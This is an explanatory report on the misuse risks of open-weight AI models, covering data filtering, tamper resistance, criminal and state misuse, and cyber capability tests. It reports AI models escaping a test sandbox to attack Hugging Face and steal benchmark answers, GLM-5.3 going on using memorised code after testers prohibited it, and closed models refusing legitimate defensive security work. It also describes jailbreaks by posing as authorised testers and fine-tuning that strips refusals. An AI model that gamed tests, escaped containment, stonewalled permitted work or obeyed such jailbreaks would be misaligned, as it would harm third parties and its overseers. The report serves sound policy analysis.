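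A second defence, circuit breaking, reduced the problem. It trains a model to keep its internal activity the same for harmless text and to scramble it for harmful text. Combining it with filtering protected the model better than either alone, but every defence the researchers tried failed when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. They also tried teaching models false biology, using papers that another AI model had rewritten with errors. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the models became more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

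The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weaker than others of their size, and a multiple-choice test is very different from an attempt to make a weapon. Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion weights, a filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to match an unfiltered one in the unwanted subject, and the gap grew with model size. Results at the frontier are less encouraging, since OpenAI's researchers tested one attempt at filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

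Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. It does not work well for general tendencies, such as abusive language or willingness to help with crime, which a model can learn from almost any part of the data. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question, because attack and defence rely on much the same knowledge. Filtering is therefore more promising against biological misuse than against the ransomware author.

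Even for biology, 10,000 steps is not an enormous obstacle. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the shortage of suitable text. The collection they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would need expert help to assemble it. That would stop many lone amateurs, the people most likely to need a model's help, but it would be a smaller problem for a state laboratory.

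### Training models to resist tampering

Filtering training data doesn't help a developer that has already trained its model, so many researchers have looked for defences to add afterwards, such as circuit breaking. In other methods, the developer simulates an attack during further training and adjusts the weights until the attack works less well.

The inventors of such methods often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best methods have lasted only several hundred training steps in independent tests, and the more resistant ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

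Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared models and defences under the same conditions in *TamperBench* to settle some of these disagreements. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a general test, since an attacker gains little from a model that agrees to everything but is no longer capable. All 21 models, including five with special defences, scored above 0.74 after the worst attack. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's general test score had already fallen from about 45% to 18% before any attack, a loss few developers would accept.

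*TamperBench* did not cover filtered training data, so its poor results don't count against *Deep Ignorance*. Most of the models it tested were also small, although two larger ones were just as easy to alter. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss tamper resistance, and the field is young. But a developer deciding what to publish today still has to assume that a determined user can undo any such defence.

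### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues believe that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically aim only to make removing them burdensome. They are not sure that developers can ever make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier. Their review sets out 16 open problems, from choosing training data to tracing models after release.

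Several of the problems concern filtering the training data. Filters would have to work in many languages, and for images and video as well as text. Developers also don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. Mistakes are expensive because they may only become apparent at the end of a long training run.

Testing is also a weak point, because researchers have not agreed which attacks a model should face before release, and a defence that withstands one attack may fail against another. Casper and colleagues looked at what ten organisations had reported about their most-downloaded language models of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI had published tests of what its model could do after hostile fine-tuning. Some of the others may have done such work without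 reporting it, but outsiders cannot tell.

The review also considers ways to release only part of a model. A developer could publish some of the layers and keep the rest on its own servers, so nobody could run the whole model without the developer's cooperation. With small models, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody knows how much harder this would be with a large one. Another idea is to publish the model in encrypted form and keep control of the encryption, but existing methods can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, and Llama 3.1 405B has about ten thousand times as many.

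Other researchers are working on hidden marks that would identify a model even after someone alters it. Current marks often vanish when people compress a model, fine-tune it or merge it with another. Better ones would help investigators find out which model an attacker used, but would do little to prevent the attack. Casper and colleagues add that private companies have limited incentives to fund any of this research.

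### Jailbreaks, copying and theft

Supporters of open release reply that closed models aren't secure either. Bengio and colleagues report that attempts to bypass the safeguards of leading models still succeed at a fairly high rate, though less often than they used to.

But a jailbreak has to keep working throughout a complicated attack, which will probably require many answers over weeks or months. Each request gives the developer another chance to notice, ban the account and fix the weakness for everyone. Someone running an uncensored copy has got past the safeguards permanently and can experiment without being watched. This hardly matters for a single fraudulent letter, which takes only one successful request, but it matters much more for a long project such as developing a weapon. Monitoring is far from perfect, and an attacker can spread requests over several accounts. Bengio and colleagues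 also warn that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, so publishing one model can make another less safe.

Competitors can also copy a closed model's abilities by distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. This doesn't require the weights, and a company that sells answers to the public can't rule it out. But the copier has to collect many answers, which may attract attention, and then pay for the training. If the filters have blocked answers about dangerous viruses, the copier won't have those to train on. Once the copy exists, the original developer has no more control over it than over a model it published itself.

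Theft is the most serious point in the open-source reply, because a thief gets the actual weights, possibly of a model more capable than any the public can download. A thief would probably want to keep the weights secret, so far fewer people would have them than after an open release, but a hostile state might be one of those few. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some security improvements could come quickly, but securing the buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and dishonest employees, while others have made no public commitment on security. A company that keeps a model closed because it is dangerous needs security proportionate to that danger.

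## What malicious users have done with AI so far

The clearest harm people have done with open models is using image generators to depict the sexual abuse of children and to make pornography of real women without their consent. Fraudsters, hackers and terrorists have also used AI, but it is often harder to establish which models they used.

### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts may legally view child sexual abuse material to get it taken down. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 that showed realistic abuse, 14% more than the year before according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The analysts placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of the criminal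 videos that were not made with AI. Still images have since increased faster. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

The IWF can count only what its analysts find, and AI material is still a small share of the abuse imagery they handle. American figures are much larger but harder to interpret. The national tip line received more than 400,000 reports connected to generative AI in 2025, up from 4,700 in 2023. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) points out that this figure counts tips rather than victims or images, and that many of the tips don't establish what part AI played.

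IWF's analysts read the forums where offenders discuss which tools they prefer. Most offenders choose models they can download, which accept any request and run without supervision. Some dark-web forums ban members who try to use hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might keep records that identify them. The custom models that offenders trade are further evidence of this preference. In December 2025 IWF found 202 of them on a single forum, including some that imitated known abuse victims, child actors and young athletes.

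Most custom models of this kind are small add-ons to a public image generator, made with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. If one layer of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. The correction can be the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold only about 65,500 numbers. The file is small enough to share easily, and an ordinary home computer can produce it. Artists use LoRAs to capture a drawing style, and companies use them to adapt language models cheaply.

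Much of this began with Stable Diffusion, which spread to home computers in 2022. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, released that November, but people who wanted explicit pictures kept using version 1.5, which the company could not recall. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed more than 1,000 images of child abuse in LAION-5B, the huge collection of web images that the early versions were trained on.

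In May 2024, US federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with making thousands of sexual images of children with Stable Diffusion. According to the prosecutors, Instagram reported him after he sent some of the images to a 15-year-old boy, and investigators then found others on his laptop. No company would have had anything to report if he had not shared the images.

### Sexual images of real people

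Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute searched public model-sharing sites for add-ons that imitate a particular person. In 2025 they reported finding nearly 35,000, downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% imitated women, from film stars to people with small social media followings, and making one took as few as 20 photographs. Many of the add-ons were labelled as intended for sexual images. The files were public, so they certainly belonged to open models. The download count doesn't show how many images people made, or whether one person downloaded the same file several times.

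Most people who make fake nudes upload a photograph to a website or app that "undresses" the person in it, without downloading a model themselves. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had attracted 200 million visits in six months. The complaint alleged that the operators relied on adapted versions of open models, including Stable Diffusion. In such cases, the model's original developer has no control over how it is used, because the operator runs its own copy.

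Both the victims and the perpetrators are often schoolchildren. According to IWF, a wave of fake sexual images in South Korea in 2024 affected more than 200 schools and universities, and over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, the service received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. A child who finds such an image can rarely tell which model produced it.

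Closed services have also produced such images. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of them apparently of children. "Sexualised" is a broad category, and most of the images would not have met IWF's criminal threshold. But in January 2026 IWF said it had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum where users claimed to have made them with Grok, so not all offenders distrust hosted services.

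The Grok episode is a strong argument against assuming that closed models are safe. The tool was free, required no skill and was built into a popular social network, so it probably reached more casual abusers in two weeks than most downloadable models do in a year. But xAI could still intervene, and could have done so much sooner. After governments threatened action, it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

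### Fraud and criminal chatbots

Fraudsters increasingly use deepfakes, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its account of the second *International AI Safety Report*. The best-known victim is the engineering firm Arup. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and the other colleagues were all fakes. Public accounts of this case, like those of most frauds, don't identify the software, because the recordings and bank transfers that police recover don't show which model was used.

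Criminal chatbots are easier to trace because their sellers advertise them. WormGPT appeared on hacking forums in mid-2023 as a ChatGPT alternative without the refusals. Its seller said it was based on GPT-J, EleutherAI's fully open model, with extra training on material about malware. In a test by the security firm SlashNext, it wrote a persuasive email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice. Its creator shut it down within weeks of the publicity.

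Later sellers reused the name because it had become a brand. In 2025, researchers at Cato Networks extracted the hidden instructions from two of the newer versions. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The other sent its customers' requests to Grok, a closed model, with instructions to ignore its usual rules. Buyers had no easy way to tell which model they were using. Other sellers had no product at all. Cisco's security researchers tried to buy a tool called FraudGPT and concluded that the seller was swindling his customers.

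Criminals also steal access to closed models. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of collecting Microsoft customers' leaked passwords and access keys. The group used them to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers and resold the access with instructions for avoiding the filters. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft cancelled the stolen keys, seized a website and named four of the alleged members. It could do this because every request had passed through its computers.

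Much of what outsiders know about crime with language models also depends on this visibility. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to calculate how much money to demand from each. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic also described a seller with little programming skill who had used Claude to write ransomware and offered it for $400 to $1,200. Both used a closed model with its safeguards in place, so neither needed an uncensored open-weight model, though one could have made these crimes harder to discover.

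### Attacks run largely by AI

In September 2025 hackers used Claude Code for a much more ambitious operation. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November and attributed it to a Chinese state group. The hackers went after about 30 targets worldwide, including financial firms and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work without direct human control, according to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*.

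The hackers chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small technical jobs. Claude scanned networks, wrote code to exploit the weaknesses it found, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from scanning to breaking in. To get past Claude's refusals, the hackers told it that it was working for a security company testing its clients' defences. This worked partly because each job looked harmless on its own. Claude also made mistakes, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

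Michal Wozniak, an independent security analyst, dismissed the affair as advanced automation that Anthropic had exaggerated. Nobody outside the company could check the 80–90% figure, which depends on how you divide an attack into tasks. The essential facts are harder to dispute, since Anthropic had the logs and had little to gain from admitting that a hostile state had misused its product so easily. The story did, however, advertise the product's abilities and the company's monitoring. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims. The campaign supports both camps, because the safeguards failed at first but the provider's control eventually ended the operation.

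The attack on Taiwan's government, which became public in August 2026, is the nearest open-source equivalent. The Israeli security firm Dream found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files documenting the operation. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the attackers took over more than 85 government accounts in four days and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. Several AI agents shared the work. They searched vulnerability databases and published security research for techniques that suited the target's systems, in what the attackers called "Learning Cycles". They also corrected their own errors, and went on to probe government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

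Reporters widely described this as an attack with open-source AI, which could mean that the model was open-source or that only the framework was. A framework is the program that gives a model its tools, keeps notes for it and decides when to call it again. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* names Hermes and OpenClaw, which it calls AI frameworks. OpenClaw is open-source, but it can work with a closed model as well as a downloaded one. CyberScoop also refers to open-source models without naming any, and SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* is similarly general. The attackers got around the safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security testing, the same trick that had worked on Claude. They would hardly have needed it with an uncensored variant, so they may have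 used an ordinary open-weight model that still had its trained refusals, or a closed one.

The attackers' identity is also uncertain. CyberScoop refers to suspected Chinese hackers, whereas SecureWorld notes that neither Taiwan nor Dream had formally confirmed who they were. Nor were they novices. Dream emphasised that a system like this takes careful adjustment and coordination, well beyond "just" running a model. For now, the Taiwan case is good evidence that free software can organise a serious attack, but weaker evidence that the attack depended on open weights. (The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's models, was not malicious use by a person.)

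### Terrorists and armed groups

UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, began a project in August 2025 on how malicious actors could get hold of AI. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) set out two stages: mapping the routes by which AI could reach such actors, then judging whether existing arms-control measures could be adapted to block those routes. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, published by UNIDIR in November 2026, Lopez Conte describes the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors as a growing risk and argues that policy has not kept up.

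The publicly known cases are modest by comparison. Supporters of Islamic State put out news bulletins with AI-generated presenters in 2024, using software that nobody has publicly identified. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier killed himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. He had asked ChatGPT, a closed service, about explosives. OpenAI said the answers repeated information already on the internet and included warnings. That May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI said he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives but didn't name the program in its public complaint.

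Neither bomber needed an open-weight model, and people could have carried out either attack before chatbots existed. But both men turned to AI for advice when they wanted to cause an explosion, so some violent people do think of using it.

### Why closed models appear so often

Outside sexual imagery, most well-documented cases involve closed models. The difference in how misuse of open and closed models is reported would produce this pattern even if criminals used both equally. The pattern alone therefore doesn't establish that open weights add little to crime, though supporters of open release could read it that way.

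Public reports probably understate the share of AI-assisted attacks that use downloaded models. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious attacks with closed models and 100 with downloaded ones. If the closed models' providers detect and publish 30 of the attacks on their systems, and outsiders discover 3 of the others, the public will hear of ten times as many closed-model attacks. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the gap is likely to be large because a downloaded model running on an attacker's own computer sends nothing to the company that made it.

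Outsiders generally learn about such attacks because the attackers were careless. Dream had the archive from Taiwan, and the security company Trend Micro used leaked conversations to establish that an AI agent had helped a group compromise six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Press reports on what appears to be the same campaign named Claude as the main tool, so providers don't catch everything either. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes another attack, which researchers reconstructed from a session log that a more careful attacker would have deleted. After one instruction from a person, the agent compared ten families of software products to find a more promising target, and well-configured systems stopped it.

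Sometimes a closed provider discovers the misuse of an open model. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably Chinese, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a surveillance tool meant to find posts about protests against China in Western countries. The tool appeared to run on Meta's Llama. If the users had used an open-weight model for the debugging too, OpenAI would not have found out.

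Other biases work in the opposite direction. Closed services have far more users, so they probably have more criminals too. Their reports are voluntary, so a company that doesn't look for abuse, or doesn't publish what it finds, will seem to have none. People can count the downloadable models built for abuse, but they have no similar way to count what a closed service produces in private conversations.

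Sexual imagery is an exception because offenders swap both the pictures and the models that made them. IWF can sometimes read the name of a model or LoRA in the data attached to an image, whereas phishing emails and malicious code don't come with such data. IWF cannot detect people who make such images offline and never share them, and it believes the true scale is considerably larger than its counts.

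### No catastrophe so far

None of the known cases did harm on the scale of a whole population, which counts against the most alarming predictions. Anyone has been able to download capable language models since LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and uncensored variants have been available for most of that time. If access to any of these models were enough to make mass killing easy, someone would probably have tried it by now, and people would have noticed a successful attack even if they didn't know the attacker had used a model.

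But less than four years without a catastrophe is a short time from which to estimate the rate of a rare event. If such attacks happened at random, at an average rate of *r* per year, the probability of seeing none in 3.75 years would be e^(−3.75*r*). That probability is above 5%, the usual statistical threshold, for any rate below about 0.8 per year, so the absence of catastrophes rules out only rates higher than about four every five years, which nobody would consider acceptable. The calculation also assumes that the danger has been constant, but the models available for download in 2026 are far more capable than LLaMA was.

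The absence of large-scale attacks has several possible explanations, with different implications for release. Perhaps hardly anyone wants to kill on that scale. Perhaps some people do, but the models haven't given them enough help, in which case a better model could make an attack possible. Evidence of failed attempts would help distinguish between these explanations, but a person who asked a downloaded model for help with a pathogen, got nowhere and gave up would have left no trace.

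## Cyberattacks: what downloadable models can do, and for whom

Past attacks give only a rough idea of what the newest models could do, so governments, companies and universities also test them on software with known flaws and on simulated networks. The results changed quickly in 2026. In July, the strongest open-weight model failed every time it tried to take full control of the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. By the end of October, researchers had used a different open-weight model to break into six recent versions of Firefox.

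### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. The attacker first has to find one, either by studying the program or by reading about a flaw that many users haven't fixed yet. The attacker then writes an exploit, which is code or data that takes advantage of the flaw. This is usually much harder than finding the flaw, because modern software has several layers of protection. An early version of an exploit may only crash the program. A better one can read or change the computer's memory, and the best let the attacker run any instructions inside the program, which is called arbitrary code execution.

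A ransomware gang that gets into a receptionist's computer still has to obtain passwords, reach other machines, find the important data and the backups, and finish before anyone notices. These stages require different skills, so testers measure them separately.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find a known flaw in real source code and confirm it by triggering an error | Share of 1,507 tasks solved |
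| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into exploits | Average progress towards arbitrary code execution |
| ExploitGym | Turn a reported flaw in popular software, such as the Linux kernel, into a working exploit | Number of tasks solved, out of nearly 900 |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines | Steps completed, out of 32 |
| CyScenarioBench | Plan and carry out attacks with several dependent stages | Scenarios completed, out of 13 |

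Finding flaws is roughly as useful to defenders as to attackers, since a programmer can repair a flaw without exploiting it. The ability to write exploits is more worrying because attackers depend on exploits far more than defenders, who usually write them to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix first. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) considers a model that can act on vulnerabilities much more dangerous than one that can only find them.

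### Kimi K3 in July

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

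A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the simulated network attack, The Last Ones. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven of theirs. One success in ten shows that K3 can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in.

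The comparison with American models overstates the difference for criminals. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal who buys access to the public versions has to get past those safeguards and avoid a ban before getting the same performance. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so its 32% was close to what a criminal could have had immediately.

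### Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in The Batch, notes that customers could already use the model through Z.ai's own service while selected security partners evaluated it.

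Z.ai wrote on the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai intended to teach the model to discover flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew even more because the training happened to reward that too. A developer trying to improve a model's programming may therefore end up with a model that is also capable of hacking.

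In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly ahead of the leading American models. It did less well at writing exploits, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's result but far below the best American score of 78%. With six hours per task on ExploitGym, it solved 130 tasks, compared with 293 for the best American model. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that when Z.ai ran the model on real software, it found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old.

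A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying the release of weights. The two-week delay gave the security partners time to look for urgent problems, but few large organisations could find and repair all their vulnerable systems that quickly. Z.ai also said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is part of the downloaded file.

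### What CAISI and Anthropic found

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the American frontier, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*

Anthropic then published a more alarming account on 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders in April because it could write exploits. Blanco gives the detailed figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On 100 tasks from one of Anthropic's private tests, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 6%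 and GLM-5.2 in none.

Anthropic also gave GLM-5.3 to an expert. In one day, with less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to bypass the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The tests measured whether the model would cooperate, but they did not run the resulting code, so they don't show how many of the attacks would have succeeded. The 100% figure was for a copy that the researchers had altered to stop refusing, which cost them about $4,400 in computing at the first attempt. Outsiders cannot alter Claude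 this way because Anthropic has not published its weights, so the 100% figure reflects the form of release more than the quality of Z.ai's training. The 64% figure reflects worse on Z.ai because the researchers reached it without changing the model.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would benefit if customers or governments came to distrust free Chinese models. Lawfare cites a source close to the Trump administration who said leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to look for independent confirmation, especially of the claim that Claude resisted every attempt. Fasano and colleagues did acknowledge that defenders could also use GLM-5.3's abilities.

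### Independent tests

Japan's AI Safety Institute published results for GLM-5.3 on 30 October that support the main finding about exploits. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the model averaged 8.34 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on 8 of the 41 tasks, including arbitrary code execution on 7. GLM-5.2 reached the top tier on none, and Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, on one. Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 works out at about 8.7 points. CAISI got about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers made one.

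The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion, because in its first run GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, well below its predecessor. The testers found from the logs that the model had never submitted anything for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the program that passed information to the model, ran the test again with the same weights and got 8.34. A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up, and anyone who has downloaded a model can keep adjusting the set-up until it works. The institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

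The security company Irregular used CyScenarioBench to test whether GLM-5.3 could carry an attack through several stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused nothing and completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once. It found other routes through the simulated networks when its first attempts failed, and it repaired its own tools. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model, though closed models had begun to show similar abilities in December 2025.

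Irregular also found that high scores may partly reflect memorisation. When it hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model often compared the altered code with the original, which it had memorised in training. This helped in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and the model kept doing it after the testers prohibited it. ExploitBench has a similar weakness, because the flaws it tests are public and a model may have seen discussions of them or working exploits.

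Memorisation can't explain success with flaws that nobody had published, such as those in Anthropic's browser trial, and it is unlikely to explain the results of an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Software makers often publish a fix in their source code days or weeks before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, and could steal a user's private files once the user visited a web page. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported to Firefox's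 maker, Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

The researchers also spent around $100,000 on computing for similar attacks on Chrome, but never broke into it. They don't find this very reassuring, because the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a newer model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says Moonshot was unusually frank for a product launch about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits.

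The model still did well in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. AISI built new simulated networks with stronger security, and K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three of them. Neither model completed the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one network represented a small company that followed basic security advice and ran antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro succeeded against this network in three of ten attempts, at about $42 per success, and refused none of the tasks.

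Moonshot's precautions may have made the model worse at writing exploits, as the company intended. But much of a network attack consists of running standard tools, reading the results and deciding what to try next, and a developer can hardly remove those skills from a model it sells as a programming assistant.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The most discussed cyberattack of the summer involved no malicious person. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, and had weakened their refusals and removed the usual filters to measure the most they could do. According to Willison's reconstruction from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's statements, the models broke out of OpenAI's isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Over a weekend they obtained passwords and other credentials and moved through several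 of Hugging Face's internal networks.

Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. The models had attacked a working technology company with security staff, which is stronger evidence of ability than any score on a simulated network. But they were closed models, more capable than any that people could download at the time.

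The investigation is the part that supporters of open weights cite most often. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the records of the attack with leading closed models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, running on their own computers, to help work out what had happened. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter in The Batch, calls this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. A later letter, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both refused security requests from the writer's own team.

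Closed providers can reduce this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version. Anthropic's programme for this, Project Glasswing, helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June, the month before the breach, OpenAI made its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive. But a company under attack can't wait for a provider to approve its application, and small organisations may not think to apply until they need help. An open-weight model is available immediately, and the victim doesn't have to send confidential records to another company.

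The case is also a limited argument for publishing every model. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would not refuse to read and explain thousands of records, which is a different task from writing an exploit. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, although it had not achieved arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench task and was much less dangerous than GLM-5.3.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

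In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security specialist Joshua Saxe argues that attackers who used hosted models always risked exposing their methods and targets, since the provider kept a record of everything. He thinks this risk discouraged many of them. With GLM-5.2 they could run long operations in private, and he expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords and malware.

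Known cases of criminals using Claude or ChatGPT suggest that this deterrent was weaker than Saxe believes, at least for some of them, although a downloaded model spares them the risk of a ban.

Saxe wants the best models, including closed ones, to reach as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get access too, and he does not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. He points out that defenders had been fixing the flaws AI found much faster than attackers had been exploiting new ones. A Lawfare writer similarly calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their systems.

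AI can help defenders the way fuzzers did. If a model finds 1,000 flaws in a program and the program's developers fix them all, attackers with the same model will find it harder to break in. GLM-5.3's 2,436 findings help defenders in this way if programmers act on them.

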